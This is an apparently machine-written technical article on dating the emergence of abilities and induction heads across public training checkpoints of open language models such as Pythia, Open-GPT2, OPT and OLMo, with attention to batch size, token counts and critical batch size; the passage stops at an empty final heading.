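# Batch size, warmup and batch ramps when comparing the training trajectories of open language models

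## Steps, tokens and the dating of emergence from public checkpoints

Developers train a language model to predict text by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points in training. Researchers test these checkpoints to find out when an ability or an internal mechanism first appears, and they compare the timing between models. For example, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracks the word predictions of several kinds of model across more than 1,400 checkpoints. Training time is commonly measured in steps (updates to the weights) or tokens (short pieces of text processed), and the choice of unit can reverse which of two models appears to develop an ability or mechanism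 first.

Which of two training runs develops a behaviour first can depend on whether progress is measured in updates or in tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose that two runs are identical except that one processes 100,000 tokens per update and the other 400,000, and that a behaviour appears after 4,000 updates in the small-batch run and after 2,000 in the large-batch run. The large-batch run needed half as many updates but twice as much text, 800 million tokens against 400 million. These figures are invented, but Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found the same reversal in models that they trained with different batch sizes.

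### Steps, batches and tokens

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the training software packs them into sequences of a fixed length C, the context size. A batch is the set of sequences used to compute one change to the model's weights, and each such change is called an optimizer step, or update.

The batch size, B, is the amount of text in a batch. Tokens are the safest unit for it, because many papers count sequences and leave the reader to find the context size elsewhere. A batch of 512 sequences holds about 262,000 tokens if the context size is 512 and about 1.05 million if it is 2,048. With B in tokens and constant throughout the run, the number of tokens processed after S steps is

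$$D = S \times B.$$

Aoyama and colleagues write the same identity as N = UBC, where U is the number of updates, B the number of sequences per batch and C the number of tokens per sequence. If the developer raises the batch size partway through training, the token count is instead a sum over steps. The batch size rose in this way in the two largest models that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues examined in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

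Outside researchers see a training run only through its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so the spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a change. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, mostly at step numbers that double from one checkpoint to the next. A change between two checkpoints spaced this way can be dated only to within a factor of two, which is as large as the discrepancy in the invented example above. Some public releases begin too late to date early changes. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, left out the Bloom models because the earliest available checkpoints probably come after the change they wanted to date.

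Token counts are not perfectly comparable across model families either. Different families often use different tokenizers, and a tokenizer that splits words more finely produces more tokens from the same text. For this reason, Michaelov and colleagues counted whole words instead of tokens when they compared model predictions with the frequencies of word sequences.

### Gradient noise

At each step the software computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the prediction error (the loss) would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over all the training text at every step would take far too much computation, so the software estimates it from a batch, a sample of that text, much as a poll estimates the views of an electorate from a thousand voters. The sampling error is called gradient noise.

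The effect of a larger sample is the same as in polling. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write the batch gradient as the average of the gradients $g_i$ of $n$ individual examples:

$$G_{\text{est}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{est}}] = G, \qquad \operatorname{cov}(G_{\text{est}}) = \frac{\Sigma}{n}.$$

Here G is the true gradient and Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary around it. The batch gradient equals G on average at any batch size, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Quadrupling the batch size therefore cuts the variance to a quarter and the typical error to half.

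The formula strictly holds only when the examples are drawn independently. Tokens in one sequence usually come from the same document and resemble each other, so doubling the sequence length probably reduces noise less than doubling the number of sequences, even though both double the tokens per step. This is one reason to record the number of sequences and their length separately.

The invented example has two limiting cases. In the equal-token case, each large-batch step does the work of four small-batch steps, so the behaviour appears in both runs at 400 million tokens, which the large-batch run reaches at step 1,000. In the equal-step case, a large-batch step achieves no more than a small-batch step, so the behaviour appears in both runs at step 4,000, when the large-batch run has processed 1.6 billion tokens. McCandlish and colleagues expect training to be close to the equal-token case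 when batches are small and their gradients are mostly noise, provided that the developer also adjusts the step size. Training approaches the equal-step case when batches are so large that any two give nearly the same gradient, because enlarging them further then adds little. Between these limits, the behaviour appears in the large-batch run at an earlier step, but after more tokens, than in the small-batch run.

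### The learning rate and Adam

The learning rate determines how far the weights move in the direction given by the gradient. The simplest method subtracts the learning rate times its gradient from each weight. Developers rarely hold the learning rate constant. They raise it from near zero to a peak during warmup, the opening phase of training, then lower it during decay, often along a cosine curve. A step early in warmup therefore moves the weights less than a step at the peak, although both count as one step and use the same amount of text.

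Warmup length has no agreed unit. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), a study of how models acquire grammar, gives it as 10,000 steps. Olsson and colleagues give it as 1.5 billion tokens for their small models, and Aoyama and colleagues as 1 percent of the run. The choice of unit matters when batch sizes differ. If the batch is four times as large, a warmup fixed in steps covers four times as many tokens, while a warmup fixed in tokens takes a quarter as many steps.

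Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced the Adam optimizer in *Adam*, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists it among the most common. In the form given in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026), Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ for recent gradients and $v$ for their squares. It then changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero.

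Because Adam divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, gradient noise affects the length of a step as well as its direction. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by nearly the full learning rate, while a weight whose gradient changes sign at random hardly moves, because $m$ averages out towards zero and $v$ does not. A larger batch reduces the random part of the gradient, and with it $v$, but not the consistent part. It can therefore move the weights further in a useful direction at each step, even at the same learning rate.

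### Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

Researchers have dated many kinds of change in this way, both in models' behaviour and in their internal mechanisms. Chen and colleagues distinguish a "structure onset", when the model's attention begins to follow grammatical relations, from a "capabilities onset", when the model begins to judge difficult sentences correctly. The best-measured of these changes is the emergence of the induction head, an internal mechanism.

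Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to one, and passes on information from them in those proportions. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" comes up again, the head puts its weight on "Curie" and makes it a more likely next word. This pattern is usually written as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

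The mechanism usually takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. "Curie" then carries the information that "Marie" preceded it, and the induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to find "Curie". A standard transformer with a single layer cannot do this, because its heads cannot use the output of other heads. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for most of the improvement in prediction that a model gets from a longer context. Their evidence is causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

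"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens: prefix matching, where the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and copying, where the head's output raises the probability of that token. Using random tokens rules out memorised word pairs as an explanation. In ordinary text, a head might raise the probability of "Curie" after "Marie" because the pair is common in the training data. The test needs no human labels and runs on any model, so it is convenient for comparing model families.

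The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the definition. The researcher generates a random sequence x, commonly of 50 tokens, and feeds it to the model twice in a row. For head h in layer l, Aoyama and colleagues compute

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right),$$

where α is the attention weight from one token to another. With 50 tokens, the token at position 73 already stood at position 23, so the score counts the weight that the head puts on position 24. A perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would score between 0.01 and 0.02. The usual practice is to take the highest score among all heads at each checkpoint and plot it over training.

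Scores depend on the details of the procedure. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 50 tokens repeated twice. Short contexts inflate the score, because a head with few tokens to choose from will often attend to the right one by chance. In a simulation by Aoyama and colleagues, a model with a context size of 4 needed a score of 0.72 to exceed chance at the 1 percent level, while one with a context size of 16 needed 0.16.

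*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) instead subtracts the attention on a wrong answer from the attention on the right one. One can also check whether the model's top guess is correct, without looking at the heads. This tends to register the change later, because a model can learn a great deal before its accuracy changes, for example by moving the right token from last place among 50,257 to second.

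### Three rules for dating an onset

An onset is the point at which a measured behaviour or mechanism begins to rise, under a stated rule. The rule has to be stated because a real curve bends gradually and has no single obvious starting point.

The simplest rule dates emergence to the first checkpoint at which the metric exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Aoyama and Wilcox use this rule because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations than one based on slopes. Its weakness is that the threshold is arbitrary, and a high one dates the middle or end of a slow rise. The date also rounds up to the next checkpoint, so if the checkpoints are at 100 and 200 million tokens, a crossing at 110 million is dated to 200 million.

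Another approach looks for the steepest slope. Aoyama and colleagues attribute this rule to Chen and colleagues, though the formula in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* actually looks for the sharpest bend:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \left\{[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\right\}.$$

This is the point where the slope increases most over an interval Δ, which is roughly the point of maximum acceleration. On a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve, acceleration peaks when the metric has covered about 21 percent of its climb, and the slope peaks at 50 percent. The point of maximum acceleration is closer to what most people would call a beginning. Both versions compare neighbouring measurements, so a single noisy checkpoint can distort either result.

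Aoyama and colleagues fit a piecewise linear function with three connected segments, one each for the flat start, the abrupt rise and the plateau. They take the first knot, where the flat segment meets the rising one, as the onset. The fit uses the whole curve and can place the onset between two checkpoints. However, it assumes that the curve has all three phases, and a run that stops before the plateau does not.

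Within a single run, the choice between steps and tokens cannot change the date given by the threshold rule, because the same checkpoint passes the threshold first whatever the horizontal axis shows. The slope and knot rules depend on the shape of the curve. If the batch size is constant, switching from steps to tokens only rescales the axis, and both rules pick the same moment as long as Δ is rescaled by the same factor. A logarithmic axis or a batch size that changes during the run stretches the axis unevenly, which changes the curve's shape and can move the date.

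The difference between steps and tokens causes more difficulty when comparing runs than within a single run. If all models in a family share one constant batch size, they all see the same number of tokens per step, so any ordering in steps is also an ordering in tokens. Between families, the number of tokens per step usually differs, and the literature has no settled convention for which unit to use. Chen and colleagues date their onsets in steps, as Michaelov and colleagues do with their behavioural phases. Olsson and colleagues plot against tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues show both. To compare these dates, a reader has to know how steps and tokens relate in each model family, and when the choice of unit changes which model appears to come first.

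## Recovering the relation between steps and tokens in each model family

When the batch size is constant, the number of tokens processed by a given step is the step number multiplied by the tokens per step. Developers do not always state the tokens per step. Some give the number of sequences per batch and the context size, some give only rounded totals, and some provide little more than checkpoint file names. A reader can recover the figure by multiplying the sequences per batch by the context size and comparing the product with the reported totals of tokens and steps. The reader can then check that the step numbers in the checkpoint names are steps that the developer actually ran.

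### The procedure applied to Pythia

Pythia is a family of models that EleutherAI, an open research group, trained for studies of how language models change during training. The main models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, report a batch of 1,024 samples with a sequence length of 2,048 for every size, which gives

$$B = 1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ tokens per step.}$$

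*Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* reports that each model trained on 299,892,736,000 tokens. Dividing this total by the batch size of 2,097,152 tokens gives exactly 143,000, the step number of the final checkpoint. If the batch had been smaller for part of the run, the total would have been less than 143,000 times the full batch size.

Developers split each batch across many graphics processors (GPUs), and a configuration file may list only one GPU's share. A reader can easily mistake that share for the full batch size. Comparing the calculated number of tokens with the reported total also reveals this error. Biderman and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the 70-million-parameter model. If each GPU held a full copy of the model, its share was 32 sequences. A reader who took 32 for the batch size would calculate 65,536 tokens per step and 9.4 billion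 tokens for the whole run, about 3 percent of the reported total. Some training software also adds up gradients over several passes before it updates the weights, and the batch size has to include the sequences from all of those passes.

The token axis counts tokens processed, including repeats. EleutherAI trained a second copy of each model on a version of the same text collection, the Pile, with near-duplicate documents removed. That version holds about 207 billion tokens, so the training data for these models begins to repeat at about step 98,700, and training ends after roughly one and a half passes. At 250 billion tokens, the two copies are therefore at the same step but have processed different amounts of repeated text. This difference hardly matters for changes in the first few billion tokens.

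Biderman and colleagues say that their batch is four to eight times the standard size for models with fewer than a billion parameters. They used it for every Pythia model to keep the sizes consistent, and they found no problems with convergence. Because the batch size is the same, comparing Pythia models at equal steps also compares them at equal tokens. This often isn't true when comparing a small Pythia model with a small model from another developer, who probably used a smaller batch.

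### Families with other batch sizes

Stanford's Mistral project, which is unrelated to the company of that name, trained the Open-GPT2 models as open versions of GPT-2. Michaelov and colleagues describe batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens per step, and runs of 400,000 steps, which comes to about 210 billion tokens. A Pythia step processes exactly four times as many tokens as an Open-GPT2 step. Michaelov and colleagues also used the Open-GPT2 batch size for 18 models of their own, the Parc models. They trained these for 4,000 steps, or 2,097,152,000 tokens, which Pythia covers in its first 1,000 steps.

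Batch size varies within Meta's OPT family. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) lists batches from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model to 4 million for the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, used 2 million. All the models trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were distinct, so the number of steps ranges from 600,000 down to 75,000. If a behaviour appeared at step 10,000 in the smallest model and at step 6,000 in the 13-billion-parameter model, the larger model would have taken fewer steps to show it but far more tokens, 24 billion against 5 billion. A study of how model size affects timing in OPT has to account for these differences in batch size before it compares OPT with other families.

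Rounding limits the precision of these figures. "0.5M" may mean 500,000 tokens or 524,288, the nearest power of two. Over 600,000 steps, that is the difference between 300 billion and 315 billion tokens, so a total calculated from the rounded batch size may be off by about 5 percent.

If a model's batch size is missing, you can calculate it by dividing the token count of any checkpoint by its step number. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of early training, includes a table of public checkpoint suites and their drawbacks. In that table, the checkpoints of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, are 40,000 steps or about 94.4 billion tokens apart, which gives 2.36 million tokens per step. The first intermediate checkpoint of TinyLlama, another small open model, is at step 5,000 and 10 billion tokens, which gives about 2 million tokens per step.

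Dividing tokens by steps gives the batch size in tokens, which is enough to convert steps into tokens. A reader who also wants to estimate gradient noise needs the number of sequences per batch, which the division does not determine. For example, both 1,152 sequences of 2,048 tokens and 576 sequences of 4,096 would fit the SmolLM3 figure.

The Allen Institute for AI includes the step and token count in the checkpoint names of OLMo 2, its second family of open models. The names have the form "stage1-stepXXX-tokensYYYB", with tokens given in billions. Dividing tokens by steps gives a more accurate number of tokens per step for a late checkpoint than for an early one. An error of one billion tokens is negligible at step 928,000, the last that He and colleagues used, but could exceed the true count at step 150.

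The table below gives each family's configuration. A dash marks a value to look up in the developer's own report or configuration file. For TinyLlama, SmolLM3 and the three larger-batch models of Pythia's first release (which EleutherAI calls v0), tokens per step is the reported total number of tokens divided by the reported total number of steps.

| Family | Sequences per batch | Context size | Tokens per step | Total steps | Earliest checkpoints and spacing | Source |
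|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, current release | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,097,152 | 143,000 | 0; 1 to 512, doubling; then every 1,000 | Biderman and colleagues |
| Pythia v0: 70M, 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | – | – | 2,097,152 | 143,000 | Every 1,000, from 1,000 | EleutherAI |
| Pythia v0: 160M, 410M, 1.4B | – | – | 4,194,304 | 71,500 | Every 500, from 500, under doubled labels | EleutherAI |
| Open-GPT2 | 512 | 1,024 | 524,288 | 400,000 | 0, 10, 20, 40, 80, 100, 200 and on (those used in the study) | Michaelov and colleagues |
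| OPT 125M | – | – | 0.5M | 600,000 | 2,000, then every 4,000; wider after 40,000 | Xia and colleagues |
| OPT 1.3B | – | – | 1M | 300,000 | As for 125M | Xia and colleagues |
| OPT 6.7B | – | – | 2M | 150,000 | As for 125M | Xia and colleagues |
| OPT 13B and 30B | – | – | 4M | 75,000 | 2,000, then every 4,000 | Xia and colleagues |
| OPT 175B | – | – | 2M | 150,000 | 4,000, then every 4,000, with gaps | Xia and colleagues |
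| OLMo 7B (April 2024) | – | – | – | – | Sparser before 1,000 than OLMo 2 | He and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B, stage 1 | – | – | – | At least 928,000 | 150, 600, 700, 850, 900, 1,000 and on (those used in the study) | He and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, stage 1 | – | – | – | – | None between 0 and 1,000 | He and colleagues |
| LLM360 Amber | – | – | – | – | 360 checkpoints, not numbered by step | He and colleagues |
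| TinyLlama | – | – | About 2M | – | First intermediate checkpoint at 5,000 | He and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | – | – | 2.36M | – | Every 40,000 | He and colleagues |

### Pythia's relabelled checkpoints

The two releases of Pythia need separate rows because their batch sizes differ. According to EleutherAI's model card for *pythia-6.9b-v0*, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters originally trained for 71,500 steps with batches of 4 million tokens, with a checkpoint every 500 steps. EleutherAI then renamed their checkpoints to match those of the other models. The checkpoint called "step1000" therefore holds the weights after 500 steps for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but after 1,000 steps for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

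After the renaming, multiplying any checkpoint label by 2,097,152 gives the correct number of tokens for every v0 model. Three of the eight sizes took half as many steps, each on twice as much text, so their labels are double the actual number of steps.

These three sizes are also scattered through the range. From smallest to largest, the v0 models used 2, 4, 4, 2, 4, 2, 2 and 2 million tokens per step. If a larger batch makes a behaviour appear after fewer steps but more tokens, a plot of onset against model size would zigzag because of the differences in batch size. Someone who studied only the 160-million, 410-million and 1-billion models could mistake the effect of the batch change for an effect of model size.

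The current release does not have this problem. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-70m* gives 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens for all models, as do Biderman and colleagues. It also lists the early checkpoints from step 0 to step 512, whereas the v0 card lists only the 143 evenly spaced ones. A study that uses Pythia checkpoints from before step 1,000 is therefore probably using the current release. For other studies, the safest evidence is the exact name of the downloaded model, since the older models have the suffix "v0".

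EleutherAI also renamed every model in the suite in January 2023, so 125M became 160M, 1.3B became 1.4B and 13B became 12B. A paper that dates an onset in "Pythia-350M" is describing the model now called 410M. If the paper used the first release, its step numbers may need halving too.

### Other labels that can mislead

Amber, a model from the open-source project LLM360, has checkpoints numbered from ckpt_000 to ckpt_359. The numbers give only each checkpoint's position in a list, so He and colleagues left the model out. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, each interval is about 0.28 percent of the run, and a reader who knows the total number of tokens can convert the labels to token counts. The reader also has to find out whether ckpt_000 is the untrained model or the model after the first interval, because this shifts every token count by one interval. In a run of one trillion tokens,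 one interval would be 2.8 billion tokens, more than Pythia processes in its first 1,000 steps.

Training in stages creates a different ambiguity. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, in three stages, of which the first was by far the closest to ordinary pretraining and the last extended the model to long texts. If a developer restarts the step count at each stage, "step 1000" refers to several sets of weights. The number of tokens processed is then

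$$D = D_{\text{earlier}} + S_{\text{stage}} \times B_{\text{stage}},$$

where the first term is the total for all earlier stages and the second uses the step count and batch size of the current one. The "stage1" in an OLMo 2 checkpoint name is therefore part of the date, and a citation should keep it. Onsets in the first few billion tokens fall in the first stage, where the extra term is zero, but a late change in behaviour may not.

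Some descriptions count a batch in documents, examples or instances. Documents vary in length, so a batch of 1,000 documents has no fixed number of tokens. "Example" may mean a document or a packed sequence of fixed length. Biderman and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by giving the length of their "samples". If a description is ambiguous, dividing total tokens by total steps gives the average number of tokens per batch, which is safe to use only if the batch size was roughly constant.

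A checkpoint can also be faulty or missing even when its step label is correct. Xia and colleagues had to leave out several OPT checkpoints, including the one at step 180,000 in the smallest model, which widened the gap there from 20,000 steps to 40,000. He and colleagues found that the output layer saved at step 116,000 of Pythia-1B is abnormal. They took the model's internal states from step 47,000 and passed them through the output layers of later checkpoints. The prediction loss was 2.50 with the layer from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. A researcher who looked only at the model's predictions might mistake the jump in loss for a real change in the model.

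### The resolution limit

Even with correct labels, checkpoints only place the onset of a behaviour within an interval. If the last checkpoint without the behaviour is at step $S_a$ and the first one with it is at step $S_b$, the onset lies between $B S_a$ and $B S_b$ tokens, where $B$ is the batch size in tokens. With the same checkpoint schedule, a run with a larger batch therefore has wider intervals in tokens. For most OPT sizes, the first two checkpoints that Xia and colleagues had are at steps 2,000 and 6,000, which are 2 billion tokens apart in the smallest model and 16 billion apart in the 13-billion-parameter model.

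The limit is most severe before the first trained checkpoint. At 4,194,304 tokens per step, a suite that begins at step 1,000 begins at 4.2 billion tokens, and its checkpoints can show only that an earlier change had happened by then. Studies of Pythia have found several changes that such a suite would miss. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tested when models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia the preference begins to develop by about 100 million tokens, or about step 48, between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. Olmo 3 seems to follow a similar course afterwards, but it has no public checkpoints near the beginning of the change, so the released weights can't show whether it starts at the same point.

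Induction heads may emerge before or after a suite's first checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues, as He and colleagues cite them, place the emergence of induction heads in large models at roughly 1 to 2 percent of training, which is 3 to 6 billion tokens in a run as long as Pythia's. A suite whose first checkpoint is at 4.2 billion tokens could capture a late onset but miss an early one. The recorded dates would then be biased late unless the researcher reported the early onsets as "before the first checkpoint".

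A lack of early checkpoints can also change what kind of development a researcher sees. He et al. studied the readout, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They broke its development into thousands of components and classified each by when it grew and shrank. With the full set of Pythia-1B checkpoints, 24 percent of the components rose early and then decayed. When they analyzed the same model starting from step 256, or about 537 million tokens, the figure fell to 0.02 percent. Someone comparing Pythia-1B with a family whose checkpoints begin later could easily conclude that only Pythia has such components.

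Among the suites in the table, the current Pythia release and Open-GPT2 have the best coverage before step 1,000. OLMo 2 7B also has several checkpoints in that range, and the earliest one in the study by He and colleagues is at step 150. They rejected the first OLMo because its coverage is thinner and Olmo 3 because it has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. TinyLlama, SmolLM3 and the public previews of OpenLLaMA start much later, with the first checkpoint of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model at step 2,500. He and colleagues found no documented schedule of early checkpoints for Cerebras-GPT.

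Looking for checkpoints "before step 1,000" can make a suite with large batches seem to start earlier than it does in tokens. The v0 version of Pythia-160M has a checkpoint at real step 500, and the current version has one at step 1,000, but both come after 2.1 billion tokens. Step 150 would be 79 million tokens into a run with Open-GPT2's batch size and 629 million into one with batches of 4.2 million tokens. Converting a suite's first few checkpoints into tokens is therefore a better way to judge whether it starts early enough for dating early changes in training.

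Checkpoint spacing matters less later in a run. From step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so an onset between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is uncertain by a factor of two, but an onset between steps 20,000 and 21,000 is uncertain by only 5 percent. SmolLM3's spacing remains coarse for much longer, since each interval covers almost a third as much text as a whole Pythia run.

### Differences between tokenizers

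The same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text in different families, because their tokenizers differ. The Pythia models share one tokenizer, which EleutherAI built from the Pile, so their token counts are comparable with each other. OLMo 2 7B has a different tokenizer with a vocabulary about twice as large. Its readout has 100,352 rows, roughly one for each token in the vocabulary, compared with 50,304 in Pythia-1B. OLMo 2's tokenizer therefore probably splits the same text into fewer tokens.

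To correct for differences between tokenizers, one can run both on the same sample of text and measure the average number of bytes per token. Multiplying each token count by that average gives the amount of text in bytes. If one tokenizer averages 4.0 bytes per token and the other 4.4, a billion tokens in the second family cover as much text as 1.1 billion in the first. The sample should resemble the training data, because a tokenizer that is efficient on English prose may be much less efficient on computer code or Thai. The correction is small compared with a fourfold difference in batch size, and it matters mainly when the token counts being compared are close.

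### One conversion in full

Suppose a researcher looks for the same behaviour in Pythia and Open-GPT2, using the checkpoints in the table. In Pythia, the behaviour is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000. In Open-GPT2, it is absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000. These observations are invented, but the batch sizes and checkpoints are real.

On the step axis Pythia comes first. Its onset is at step 1,000 at the latest, and the onset in Open-GPT2 comes after step 1,000. To convert the dates, the researcher multiplies both ends of each interval by the tokens per step:

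| | Last checkpoint without the behaviour | First checkpoint with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 512 × 2,097,152 = 1,073,741,824 | 1,000 × 2,097,152 = 2,097,152,000 |
| Open-GPT2 | 1,000 × 524,288 = 524,288,000 | 2,000 × 524,288 = 1,048,576,000 |

On the token axis Open-GPT2 comes first. Its onset is at 1.05 billion tokens at the latest, and Pythia's comes after 1.07 billion. The order has reversed, and the intervals do not overlap on either axis. In general, the checkpoints show that family 1 precedes family 2 in tokens only if

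$$B_1 S_{1,b} \le B_2 S_{2,a},$$

that is, if the first checkpoint with the behaviour in family 1 comes no later than the last one without it in family 2.

The size of the lead is much less certain than its direction. The intervals are consistent with Pythia needing anywhere from 1.02 to 4 times as many tokens as Open-GPT2. Reporting only the first checkpoints with the behaviour, at 1.05 and 2.10 billion tokens, would hide this range and suggest that Pythia needed twice as much text. The direction is also uncertain, because the two intervals are only 25 million tokens apart, or 2.4 percent. If Open-GPT2's tokenizer put 3 percent more text into each token than Pythia's, the intervals would overlap when measured in bytes, and we could no longer tell which model developed the behaviour first.

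If the behaviour instead appears in Open-GPT2 between steps 2,000 and 4,000, Pythia is still clearly first in steps. In tokens, however, the Open-GPT2 interval runs from 1.05 to 2.10 billion and contains the whole of Pythia's, so we cannot tell from the checkpoints which came first. Fitting a curve to the measurements may suggest an answer, but it would depend on the shape assumed between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has no public checkpoints. It would be more direct to retrain Pythia from the start and save checkpoints more often. EleutherAI has released the code and the exact order of the training data, and the first 1,000 steps are only 0.7 percent of the original run.

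## Critical batch size and what it predicts about timing

Once the onset dates from two model families are on the same axis, part of the remaining difference may come from batch size. The size of that part depends on the critical batch size, $B_c$, above which larger batches save few steps and use many extra tokens. McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off from the effect of noise on a single gradient step. The formula limits how far batch size alone can move an onset, even when $B_c$ is unknown.

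### From one noisy step to a whole run

Suppose that a model has weights θ and loss L, and that the optimizer subtracts the learning rate η times the batch gradient $G_{\text{est}}$. If the step is small, the new loss is approximately

$$L(\theta - \eta G_{\text{est}}) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, G^\top G_{\text{est}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, G_{\text{est}}^\top H\, G_{\text{est}}.$$

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term is the gain from moving downhill, and the third is the cost of overshooting. The average over all possible batches of B examples is

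$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(\theta) - \eta |G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right),$$

where Σ again describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Noise leaves the expected gain unchanged, because the batch gradient is right on average. It adds to the expected overshoot, and a larger batch makes that addition smaller.

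The best learning rate balances the gain against the overshoot. Minimising the expression over η gives

$$\eta_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}/B}, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}.$$

Here $\eta_{\max}$ is the best learning rate for a gradient without noise, and $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement it brings. A step makes half as much progress as a noise-free step when the batch size is $\mathcal{B}$, and one eleventh as much when the batch is a tenth of that size.

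It therefore takes $1 + \mathcal{B}/B$ ordinary steps, and $B + \mathcal{B}$ examples, to match one noise-free step. Let S be the number of steps a run needs to reach a given loss, and E the amount of text it processes on the way. Adding up over the whole run at a constant batch size gives

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_c}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_c}\right), \qquad E_{\min} = B_c\, S_{\min}.$$

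$S_{\min}$ is the number of steps a run with unlimited batches would need, and $E_{\min}$ is the amount of text a run with very small batches would need. The critical batch size $B_c$ is the average of $\mathcal{B}$ over the noise-free steps up to the target. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of text.

B and $B_c$ can be measured in examples, sequences or tokens, as long as both use the same unit. Tokens seem a reasonable choice. When McCandlish and colleagues varied the number and length of the sequences for an LSTM, an older kind of language model, the critical batch size depended mainly on the total number of tokens. But their standard sequences were only 20 tokens long, so the result may not carry over fully to contexts of thousands of tokens.

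### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent (SGD), a loss that is nearly quadratic over the length of one step, and a learning rate tuned to the batch size. It also judges each step by its immediate effect on the loss. Because H is too expensive to compute for a large model, McCandlish and colleagues usually add the assumption that the loss curves equally in every direction (a well-conditioned problem). $\mathcal{B}$ then reduces to the gradient noise scale,

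$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

Language-model training breaks most of these assumptions, and McCandlish and colleagues call many of them "unfounded". Their evidence for the formula is experimental. For each task, they trained models at many batch sizes, searched for the best learning rate at each, and recorded how many steps and examples the fastest run needed to reach a series of targets. The curve fitted most of the results well, on tasks from image classification to video games.

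The formula also fits transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found a good fit across several model sizes, except at very small batches. In the paper's model with 610 million parameters, a batch of 252 sequences reached a loss of 2.563, while a batch of 63 reached only 2.579 on the same number of tokens. The formula predicts the opposite, because it implies that the smallest batch always makes the best use of text.

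The assumption that the learning rate was tuned is the hardest to defend for public model families. If η is small, the overshoot is negligible and the expected gain per step is $\eta|G|^2$, which does not depend on the batch size. Two SGD runs with the same small learning rate would then reach an onset at the same step, even with different batch sizes. Under SGD, a larger batch saves steps because it allows a higher learning rate. Under Adam, the savings depend less on raising the learning rate, because Adam's step length already responds to gradient noise.

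Developers do not usually publish the search that would show whether their learning rate was the best for their batch size. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, note that the critical batch size indicates when a larger batch still helps, but not which learning rate to use with it. A model family trained with large batches and a lower than optimal learning rate may therefore save fewer steps than the formula predicts.

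### Two runs with different batch sizes

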